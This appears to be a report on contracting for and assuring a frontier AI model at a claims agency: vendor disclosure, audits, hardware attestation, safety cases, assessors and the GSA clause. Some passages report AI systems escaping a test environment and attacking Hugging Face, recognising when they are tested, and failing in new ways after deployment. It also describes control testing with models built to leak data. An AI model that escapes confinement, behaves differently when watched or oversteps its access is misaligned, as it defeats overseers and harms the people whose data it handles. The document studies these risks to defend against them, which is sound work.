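There is evidence that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 endpoints (the addresses that receive customers' requests) at three services reselling access to well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of the model it claims to be. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed fingerprint test suggests substitution but doesn't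 prove it. They did not accuse the developers' own services, so the results matter mainly to a buyer whose vendor gets its model through an intermediary.

Detection methods have improved since Cai and colleagues wrote. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged a different base model in 78% of trials, but a slight change to the same model's randomness setting in only 8%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares 16 models and also estimates the share of requests that went to a substitute. The claims agency could prepare for such checks by saving several thousand answers during the acceptance test, then occasionally mixing the same tasks into its live work. This would probably catch a different model but might miss a quantised copy.

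### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

In 2026, South Korea's science ministry had to decide what counts as a vendor's own model. The ministry runs a competition for national AI models and gives the teams chips and data. Five teams started, and NDTV's *Korea Kicks Off AI Squid Game* describes an elimination every six months. The rules required the teams to train their models from scratch, because the country wanted AI that didn't depend on foreign developers.

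In January 2026 the ministry dropped two teams instead of the planned one. LG AI Research led all three scoring categories. NC AI fell short on its evaluation, and Naver Cloud, once a favourite, failed the independence rule. According to the ministry's briefing, transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Naver said in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used the weights of an existing open model unchanged. An encoder turns images or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. BizHankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* identifies the open model as Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reports that the vice minister likened the practice to free-riding on others' training.

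The ministry encouraged teams to use open-source software, but each team had to design and train its model itself. It objected that Naver had left borrowed weights frozen instead of starting with fresh weights and training them, as the rule required. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* gave a different reason, that Naver had fine-tuned foreign models. The ministry's transcript is the better source, but the conflicting accounts show how easily people can disagree about what a vendor borrowed.

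Naver later argued that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry did not consider this because the evaluation was over, and said Naver had never asked about encoders beforehand. Critics had also questioned how two other teams, Upstage and SK Telecom, credited earlier work. The ministry read the teams' technical reports, and its experts treated the complaints as a matter of ethics that did not affect the result. The ministry then promised more specific standards, with scores that depend on how much of the training a team does itself.

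That promise came one round late. With a list of permitted components and a rule for each, Naver would have known what it could use before it spent its money. The case also shows a weakness of relying on disclosure. Naver lost its place over a fact in its own report, so a less honest team might conclude that it should disclose less. If the ministry had both sets of weights, it could check a frozen component directly by comparing them. If a team has trained the component further, the comparison takes more judgement.

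The second round led to a dispute over the funder's own secrecy. The startup Motif Technologies had joined to fill a vacant place. Its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark, while the other three scored 37, 35 and 31. The ministry dropped Motif in August. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) explains that benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts for 35 and users for 25, and that Motif did less well on usability. Only four points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, so Motif's 16-point lead over the lowest-scoring model on the index gave it an advantage of at most four points in the total.

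A vendor asked to disclose its methods can fairly expect the buyer to explain its scoring. The ministry at first withheld the teams' scores, then released some after complaints of a "blind evaluation" (Money Today, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, 2026). Motif formally objected and asked for detailed scores and criteria (Lee, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, 2026). By October the competition still had the same three teams.

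A dispute also arose over training to the benchmark. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, reports that the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the index, to investigate. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry did not change the scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but such training is hard to prove from outside, and the firm was checking its own test.

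In the third round, under way in autumn 2026, the three teams are competing for two places, which the ministry will award in February 2027. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports second-round scores of 70.6 points for SK Telecom and 69.9 for Upstage, with LG third because it came last on benchmarks. LG has since released a new version and says its combined score on 24 measures rose by more than 70% in eight weeks. The new version supports two languages, down from ten. LG made the measurements itself, and an outsider can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to other work.

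The target of Korea's national AI model project has also moved. The project aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government now accepts that this has become harder and plans a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027.

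### Contract terms, from disclosure to escrow

The cheapest way for the claims agency to learn about the vendor's methods is a disclosure schedule, a list of facts attached to the contract. The EU clauses provide good wording, requiring technical documentation that covers "recourse to pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties", how the supplier used or modified them, and under what licence. They also cover the data's origin and labelling, and signed and dated test reports. The agency could add: "The vendor shall list every component whose weights another organisation trained, and state whether the vendor trained it further." It should also ask for the system prompt, the names of subcontractors, and a list of what the vendor doesn't know.

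A warranty makes the vendor liable if a disclosure is false. The vendor could warrant that the list of components is complete, and that it trained on none of the agency's claims except those supplied for the purpose. It can't sensibly warrant that the training data contains no poisoned documents, because it has no means of finding them all. It could more honestly promise to run named checks for them. As with breaches of scope, the penalty for concealing a component should be far larger than the penalty for an honest mistake that the vendor promptly corrects.

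An audit right lets the agency check the list. Under the EU clauses, the supplier must provide, on request, "all information necessary to demonstrate compliance". It must also cooperate with an audit by letting the buyer interview staff, visit its premises and see how it manages risk. The buyer may audit once a calendar year and after any substantial modification, and may send an independent auditor. The supplier gets a reasonable period to fix any defects and is in default if it doesn't.

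IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that only the version for high-risk AI contains detailed audit terms, so a buyer that picks the light version has to add them. JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* says that private companies can adapt individual clauses too. But the clauses mostly govern information and procedure. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells objects that they contain no substantive requirements for the AI and don't cover acceptance, payment or liability. The buyer has to write the required accuracy into a blank annex, and if it doesn't, an auditor can check the paperwork but not whether the system is accurate enough.

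The definition of a substantial modification also needs work, because it covers only unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. A vendor could believe that a quantised copy does neither and not report it. The agency should require notice of any change to the weights, the system prompt or the filters, whatever the vendor thinks of its effect.

Inspection in a secure room gives the agency more access. Its testers work at the vendor's premises, on machines with no outside connection. They can read the model's internal activity and train a copy of it, but take nothing off the premises. The vendor can offer similar access remotely through an interface, described by Casper and colleagues, that lets auditors run their own analyses on the model but not copy its weights. Alternatively, auditors can develop their tests on a mock model and have the vendor run them on the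 real one. The contract should specify the number of days, the permitted operations and the computing power, because testers can do little in a secure room with one slow machine.

Hardware attestation lets the agency detect whether the vendor has substituted a different model. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's operator can't alter. It can compute a short code, called a hash, from the software and weights it has loaded, and sign it. The agency records the hash of the model that passes the acceptance test, then asks for a fresh signed hash at random times during use. If the two hashes differ, the vendor has changed something. The hash should cover the system prompt, filters and reasoning settings as well as the weights, since changing any of these can alter the model's behaviour.

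Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown from the sealed area using a small model on one chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3% and the time to the first word rose by about 16%. The slowdown may differ for a frontier model spread over many chips. Attestation also requires trust in the chip's maker, and it shows only that the model is the same one that passed the acceptance test. A model with a flaw that the test missed will still have the right hash.

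Escrow gives the agency the most control, but the EU clauses don't provide for it. An independent custodian holds a copy of the weights and releases it to the agency if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the model. The agency could then hire somebody else to retrain the model, which would reduce the hold-up problem. But it would also need the training code, suitable computers and people who understand the model. If the vendor built on another company's model, it may have no right to deposit the weights.

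A more modest requirement is probably more useful to the agency. The vendor keeps a sealed copy of every model version that has handled claims, along with its hash, for two years. If someone discovers in March that the model leaked a file in October, testers can rerun the task on the version that leaked it.

### Vendors' objections

A vendor may say that its data mix and training methods are its main advantage over rivals, and that an auditor could carry them to a competitor. Casper and colleagues answer that financial auditors protect sensitive information through confidentiality clauses, training and rules on conflicts of interest. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI developers regularly recruit from each other. That comparison is fair, but the vendor can't operate without employees, and each auditor adds to the risk they already pose. The agency can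 reduce the added risk by letting the auditor see everything but report only conclusions, plus the details that support any finding of a breach.

The theft of weights is a more serious concern, because criminals could then run the model without safeguards and harm the public as well as the vendor. The secure room and the remote interface both keep the weights on the vendor's machines, but Casper and colleagues point out that some harmless-looking outputs can allow an auditor to reconstruct them. They suggest a procedure for the vendor to challenge a particular request and have somebody rule on it. Full escrow puts a second copy of the weights in another building, and no similar procedure addresses that risk, so it will often be reasonable for the vendor to refuse.

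The EU clauses require the buyer to pay its auditor and to pay the supplier a reasonable fee for its time. The buyer owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds that the supplier failed to perform its obligations, and a dispute about the amount doesn't entitle the supplier to stop work. Two auditors working for six weeks at $400 an hour would cost the claims agency $192,000, about 0.5% of the contract price. The vendor's burden is larger if fifty customers each want six weeks in the secure room. The customers could share one audit of the base model, and each could then check only its own adaptation.

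The vendor may still refuse some of these terms, especially as the agency is a small customer. The agency should insist on the disclosure schedule, the notice of changes and the sealed copies, which cost little and reveal few secrets. It can give up other terms and restrict what the model is allowed to do instead. If the vendor won't let testers train a copy or inspect its internal activity, for instance, the agency can keep requiring a member of staff to approve every disclosure of a medical file, and charge the vendor for the wages.

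## Safety cases and independent assessors

By the time the claims agency has to accept the model, it will have test scores, a list of components and perhaps an auditor's findings. The vendor must still explain why this evidence, taken together, shows that the model is fit to work on real claims, and it does so in a safety case delivered under the contract. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

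### A safety case for the claims model

The vendor begins with one claim about the whole system, divides it into narrower claims, and gives evidence for each. The vendor also has to argue that the evidence supports each claim, for example by giving reasons to think the 31,400 test tasks resemble real ones.

In the claims contract, the main claim might read: "While the model handles up to 200,000 tasks a month in the agency's claims system, with the access controls and staff approvals in Annex C, it will attempt no more than 200 unauthorised actions a month, and no more than two will succeed." Five narrower claims could support it.

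| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The list of authorised records and tools is right for each kind of claim | Definition phase; supervisors' review of old claims | New forms and new kinds of claim |
| The model rarely attempts an unauthorised action in ordinary work | Test of 31,400 tasks; supervised trial | Reviewers miss some breaches |
| The model rarely obeys instructions that claimants have hidden | Hidden-instruction test; 300 hours of skilled attacks | Real attackers have more time |
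| The controls stop 99% of unauthorised attempts | Tests of the database; fake breaches in the staff queue | Staff may grow less attentive |
| The model behaves in use as it did in the tests | Signed hashes; comparison of test and live tasks | The model may recognise a test |

The wording limits the safety case to one use. If the agency moves the model to another office or drops the staff approvals, the vendor's claims no longer apply. The agency can also use the last column after acceptance as a list of what to keep monitoring.

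The main claim holds only if all five supporting claims do, so each can look well supported while the case as a whole remains doubtful. An assessor who is 95% sure of each supporting claim can be only about 77% sure that all five are true if the doubts are independent (0.95<sup>5</sup>), and 75% sure in the worst case.

### British defence practice

UK regulations have required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056, contains the terms that the ministry puts into its contracts. These terms require the contractor to produce a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

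The standard doesn't prescribe methods of analysis. The contractor proposes its own in a safety plan, agrees the plan with the ministry, and justifies the methods in the safety case. Under a similar contract, the claims vendor could keep its model in scope through further training, a filter, or a second model that checks the first. If it found a better method during the work, it would need the agency's consent to a new plan, but the requirement would stay the same.

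Several of the standard's other terms would suit the claims contract. The contractor must use different kinds of evidence, so that one mistaken test can't invalidate the whole argument. Its engineering work must be able to find counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. It must keep enough data for someone else to review and repeat the analysis, and it must report the assumptions and limits on safe use. It delivers its reports in instalments, beginning with incomplete versions, so that the ministry can follow the argument as it develops.

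In 2023 the ministry changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. It also warns its buyers that the contractor may owe them only a report summarising the safety case. If they want another firm to take over support of the system, the contract has to require delivery of the full case. The claims agency would need the same term to avoid depending on its vendor.

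The contractor argues that the risk is acceptable, but a named official on the buyer's side has to decide whether it is. Separate guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence says that a contract should specify how the parties will accept risk. At the claims agency, the named official would sign to accept the remaining doubts in the table.

Parts of the standard do not transfer to frontier AI. It defines safety in terms of death, injury and damage to health, so an agency worried about leaked medical records has to write its own definition of harm. The standard also states that engineers may be unable to trace a safety requirement into the workings of a machine-learning system. The contractor must then offer some other argument, but the standard doesn't specify what would be good enough. It also sets no requirements for safety culture, because a buyer cannot enforce them by contract.

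### Paying on an assessor's acceptance

The claims agency could tie $2 million of its $28 million build price to the safety case. It might pay $0.2 million for an outline with a list of hazards, $0.3 million for a draft with the first evidence, and $1.5 million when a named assessor accepts the final version. An arbitrator can easily establish whether the assessor has accepted it.

Whether the payment improves safety depends on how well the assessor can tell sound cases from unsound ones. Suppose the vendor has to spend an extra $1 million to make its case sound, and the assessor accepts 90% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones. By the formula for test-based bonuses, the smallest payment that makes the extra work worthwhile is $1 million/(0.9 − 0.2), or about $1.4 million. That minimum rises to about $3.3 million if the assessor accepts 60% of unsound cases, and no payment is large enough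 if the assessor accepts every case.

The vendor needs protection from an assessor who keeps finding new objections. The contract could give the assessor 30 working days to decide, require any rejection to name the unsupported claim and the evidence that would support it, and send disputes to the expert who already settles disagreements about test results. The assessor should also be able to accept the safety case for a restricted use only.

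### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, said in a speech that it was the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident in a war zone since the Falklands War.

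The RAF's Nimrod MR2 had a safety case, written between 2001 and 2005. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, it cost £400,000 and was written retrospectively, when the fleet had already been flying for decades. *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises all three organisations involved.

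The contractor, BAE Systems, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. These included the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained unresolved.

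The independent adviser, QinetiQ, never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

The buyer was the ministry's own project team, which the review says "outsourced its thinking". The team put a fairly junior person in charge of managing the safety case without enough supervision, didn't read BAE's reports carefully, didn't follow its own safety plan, and didn't properly appoint a safety auditor. When it dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, it classed the fatal one as "Tolerable".

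These people worked under heavy pressure to cut costs, and most assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A vendor's good record could encourage the same assumption about an AI model, though few models have a record longer than a year or two.

Someone with no knowledge of aircraft could have detected much of this by counting the unfinished entries in the reports. The claims agency could require the vendor to state on the first page how many hazards it has listed, how many remain open and which are the worst. It could also require the assessor to confirm the count. A false count would then be easy to prove.

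The review found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It recommended keeping safety cases but doing the work in-house, focusing it on the serious risks, and calling the result a "Risk Case". According to the UK Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations but rejected the new name and a proposed professional body for safety experts. In 2017, Haddon-Cave was still warning the nuclear industry about "paper safety", outsourcing, and audits that look only at process. The industry's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, covers the Nimrod failings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

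One accident, Nimrod, arguably dominates the debate about safety cases. Wilkinson, reviewing a critical paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, says that it gives Nimrod too much weight and does not show that safety cases fail. He cites published data from North Sea oil and gas in their favour. But firm evidence either way is hard to find. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 paper, still treated it as an open question which research methods could show whether the practice works. Nimrod does show that a safety case is worth little if nobody reads it, but not whether a careful reader would find the faults in an AI model, which are much harder to see than a hot pipe beside a fuel tank.

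### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024), written partly by staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out an argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The developer identifies ways the model could help with cyberattacks, tests it on proxy tasks, and argues that it can't do enough to cause serious harm. This argument won't work for the claims agency, because the agency is paying for a model that can open and change files.

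*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) fits better. It allows that the model may try to cause harm, and argues that the restrictions around the model would stop it. Testers build versions of the model that deliberately try to leak data, run them in a simulated workplace, and use the results to estimate the chance of a leak in real use. The claims vendor could run the same exercise to test the agency's access controls and staff approvals.

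In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made the broader proposal that "structured safety documentation" be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for what it does. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and did not call for them to be compulsory now. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

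Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should clean up training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating, isolate them from outside systems, keep tamper-proof records, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety document, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the document in their performance reviews. OpenAI had introduced safety cases and other new processes by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

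The people who hold the vetoes understand the model, but they all work for the developer. The November account describes reviews by OpenAI's own safety advisory group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. Under the British standard, these checks would count as the contractor checking itself, and the ministry could still appoint its own auditor. The guidelines also cover only the risks of training, not deployment. A buyer should ask to see any such document for its model, but would still need a safety case for using the model in its own office.

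The access controls around the claims model are the most secure basis for its safety case, because they don't depend on what the model intends. But a capable model can still defeat them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone.

Ordinary test results are the next best support, though the number of tasks limits what they can show. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited use by staff, failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. An honest safety case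 based on the earlier tests would have missed those failures.

Monitoring can fill part of the gap if the model's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing. A model that intends to cheat is easier to catch if it writes that intention down. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. A safety case that relies on monitoring may therefore be weaker for the next model, even if the vendor repeats every procedure.

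### Who can judge the case

The agency's own staff know what a claims officer may do and which mistakes would hurt people, so they can judge the first row of the table better than any outsider, but few of them could judge the fifth. The agency needs at least one person who can follow the whole argument and question the assessor. Otherwise it will repeat the Nimrod team's mistake of signing what others have signed.

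A paid evaluator brings technical skill that the agency lacks. It can rerun tests, look for missing hazards and ask for results that the vendor left out. But it arrives late and sees mainly what the vendor has prepared. It also needs suitable access, which the agency has to secure in its contract with the vendor before the evaluator starts.

Evaluators embedded at the developer can watch tests as engineers run them, including the ones that go badly, and raise problems while there is still time to change the training. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. But evaluators who spend every day with a team may begin to share its assumptions or hesitate to delay its launch. They would also be watching the developer's general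 practice, and may know nothing about one agency's claims system. The agency could ask them for a written statement on the base model and have its own evaluator assess the adaptation.

A registered auditor is accountable to someone besides the client. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the agency accept reports of auditor misconduct. A buyer could then check for complaints before hiring an auditor, though enrolment alone wouldn't prove that the auditor is competent.

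Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the claims agency can't sue to enforce it. The agency's own contract could require the vendor to have an external auditor and to hand over the parts of the auditor's report that concern the model it supplies.

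Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements and will support state laws until Congress acts. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed in December that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. They didn't say how anyone would enforce this. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for the capability measure its leaders favour, because the figures come from its internal code. Buyers should treat any figure in a safety case that nobody else can reproduce as the vendor's opinion.

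### Conflicts of interest and the shortage of assessors

An assessor may have a good financial reason to accept a weak case. Suppose it makes $60,000 on the claims assessment and $500,000 a year from other work for the same vendor. If rejecting the case raises its chance of losing that other work by 40 percentage points, the rejection costs it an expected $200,000 in the first year alone.

The usual remedy is for the buyer to choose and pay the assessor. Under the British standard, the contractor appoints an auditor to check that it has followed its safety plan, while the ministry appoints any independent auditor, who can also judge whether the plan was adequate. The claims agency should likewise choose the assessor, pay it a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and require it to disclose its income from the vendor. The agency could also bar the assessor from working for the vendor for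 two years afterwards.

Having the assessor work for the buyer rather than the vendor is not enough by itself. QinetiQ was advising the ministry, not BAE, and still signed reports it hadn't read. A buyer's project manager with a launch date to meet may want an easy approval as much as the vendor does. The assessor should therefore report to an official who isn't responsible for the launch.

The agency can also test the assessor. With the vendor's help, it could put three deliberate gaps into the draft, such as a claim with no evidence, and hold back part of the fee unless the assessor finds at least two. Suppose a careful reader finds each gap 80% of the time and a skimmer 20%. The careful reader passes about 90% of the time and the skimmer about 10%. If skimming would save the assessor $200,000, holding back roughly $253,000 makes careful reading more profitable. The agency must reveal the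 gaps before anyone relies on the draft.

Finding a qualified assessor may be harder than paying one. The work requires both an understanding of frontier models and the ability to find flaws in a safety argument, and many people who understand the models work for the developers. The British standard allows contractors to rely on skills from related fields and seek outside advice where formal training in a new technology doesn't exist yet. The agency could start the same way, by pairing a safety engineer from aviation or nuclear power with a specialist in attacking AI models.

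Common standards would help assessors learn from each other's work. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If the developers control this body, they will set the standards for assessing their own work, so buyers should ask for seats on it.

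Sharing assessments would do the most to reduce the number of assessors needed. Suppose fifty agencies use adapted versions of one model, and a full assessment takes 30 person-weeks. Assessing each version separately takes 1,500 person-weeks, or about 34 assessors working for a year of 45 weeks. If one team spends 24 person-weeks on the base model and each adaptation takes six, the total falls to 324 person-weeks, or about eight assessors. At $300,000 per assessor, that would cost each agency $48,000. But if the team misses a flaw in the base model, all fifty agencies miss it, so the agencies should spend some of the saving on a second team that works without seeing the first team's conclusions.

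## Changes after acceptance and control of the safeguards

An accepted safety case covers one version of the claims model, doing one job, against the attacks the testers knew about. The vendor will probably want to replace that version within a year or so, and the agency will want to add forms, tools and offices. Attackers will also find new wordings that trick the model, making it less safe to use even though nobody has changed it.

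The contract must specify who may make each kind of change, when the model must be retested, and who controls the safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and use limits that restrict what a deployed model does. In 2026 Anthropic lost its work for the Pentagon because of a disagreement over that control, and the dispute reached a federal appeals court.

### Keeping or replacing the accepted version

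Under version pinning, the vendor promises to keep running the exact version that passed the acceptance test until an agreed date. The agency can check this by comparing signed hashes.

Pinning also preserves the model's weaknesses. Suppose the accepted version breaches its scope 100 times in its first month, and the monthly count rises by 20 each month as attacks spread. It will exceed the limit of 200 in the seventh month. The contract should therefore let the vendor make urgent repairs outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks letters with the new wording, if it tells the agency the same day and tests the repair afterwards. New weights should be tested before use, because retraining can introduce new faults.

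The vendor will charge more for a long pinning period because it has to reserve chips for an old model that few other customers use. If the vendor builds on another developer's model, it can't safely promise a longer period than that developer has promised it.

The parties can agree in advance which events reopen the acceptance, and who pays for the new tests.

| Event | What happens | Who pays |
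|---|---|---|
| The vendor offers new weights | The old version stays in use until the new one passes | Vendor |
| The vendor retires the pinned version early | The successor takes the full test and the attack test | Vendor |
| The agency adds a tool, a form or an office | The acceptance doesn't cover the new use until the model passes a test on it | Agency |
| A new type of attack appears | Staff approve risky actions while testers try the attack | Vendor if the annex lists the type, otherwise the reserve for changes |
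| Blocked attempts to open records double in a month | The vendor investigates within five days | Vendor |

Repeating the full test of 31,400 tasks for every update would cost about $565,000 a year for the reviewers alone, assuming six updates a year. The agency could instead run a quick test of 3,000 tasks for $9,000, and order the full test only if the quick one finds four or more breaches. If the accepted version breaches scope in 0.5 of every 1,000 tasks and an update quadruples that rate, the quick test detects the change about 85% of the time. It raises a false alarm for about 7% of harmless updates. But it detects a doubling only about 35% of the time, so the agency should still run the full test once a year and before any change to a different base model.

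The agency also needs to be able to stop the model on suspicion. If staff overtime costs $20,000 a day while the model is off, and a real fault would do $100,000 of harm a day, stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a real fault exceeds 20%, which no arbitrator would accept as proof. To discourage careless stops, the contract could make the agency pay the vendor's standby costs whenever an investigation finds no fault.

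If the agency leaves the vendor, it will want its records, prompts and test tasks in standard formats, and it will want the old model to keep running until a replacement has passed its tests. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic in 2026, it set a 180-day deadline for removing the company's products, so six months of overlap is a reasonable starting point.

### The GSA clause, from March to October 2026

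The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared contracts for many federal agencies, has published terms on most of these points in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause changed a good deal between its first public draft and its final text.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company that supplied the AI. To comply, the vendor would have had to remove any filter that blocked requests because of company policy, but it didn't have to retrain the model or alter its weights. The same policy could therefore apparently remain if the vendor had trained it into the model. Another paragraph let the parties to an individual order revise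 both terms by agreement.

In June GSA published a revised draft. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, report that the draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work defined in the contract but kept the ban on refusals. GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. Legal 500's summary of the final clause, *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), describes a licence to use the model but does not mention the ban, so a vendor should check the clause itself before assuming that the ban has gone.

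GSA's final clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and the model receives or produces government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause covers agents, so a purchase like the claims agency's would fall under it if the agency bought through GSA. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its regulations, so it is policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the final clause in detail with the June draft.

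| Subject | March draft | June draft | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned material changes | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, including suppliers' incidents | Report within 72 hours if government data may be affected |
| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for its AI provider | A separate set of duties for each of four roles | Duties follow government data |
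| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" towards a truthful, neutral system | Truthful and nonpartisan, with no partisan judgments built in | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

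In June, GSA also replaced the March ban on foreign AI components with a preference for systems under American control. In September it removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" that it had borrowed from the White House memorandum. The vendor must still make reasonable efforts to have its model acknowledge uncertainty, and GSA kept the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. These changes weaken the vendor's duty and strengthen the buyer's right to stop using the model. That suits qualities that are hard to define, because an official can suspend a model "at any time" without having to prove that it was biased or unsafe.

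### How well the clause would protect the claims agency

Thirty days' notice of a planned change is slightly too short for the agency. Ten reviewers need about 31 days to mark the full test, so the agency would need either more reviewers or 60 days' notice. The agency has less time when the contractor gets the model from another developer and that developer retires it. The contractor then has five business days after learning of the retirement to tell the government, and must make best efforts to provide access to the successor model. If the developer gave the contractor two weeks' notice, the agency might have only one week left. Before signing, the agency should require the contractor to obtain a much longer notice period from the developer.

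Safety can also get worse without anyone planning it. The June draft gave the vendor seven days to report a change that it had found to weaken the safeguards, and the claims model handles about 47,000 tasks in that time. The final clause has separate rules for such changes and for emergencies. A one-day reporting deadline would be reasonable for this purchase.

The clause gives the vendor 72 hours from "actual knowledge" to report a material violation of its terms, so the agency still needs its own terms on searching the logs. The vendor must also report security incidents within a separate 72-hour limit and provide daily updates until it has resolved them. The final text covers incidents that may affect the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of government data. If the model opens the file of a claimant's brother, the vendor may argue that the model held valid credentials and that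 no incident occurred. The agency should therefore define an incident to include any successful breach of scope.

The clause also requires contractors to preserve evidence for 90 days after an incident, which would be too short if a leak went undiscovered for several months. GSA's final text excludes metadata and logs from the government's data, so the claims agency needs a separate term that gives it copies of ordinary logs. It may need them to prove a breach.

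At the end of a contract, the vendor must delete custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects the government's data, but it would destroy the sealed copies of earlier versions that the agency wants kept for two years. The officer should give written direction to keep those copies when the parties sign the contract.

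A flow-down rule requires the vendor to pass duties on to its subcontractors. Under the final clause, these duties apply to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model, to the extent that they handle government data. The vendor must make best efforts to check these firms, and may rely on their written attestations.

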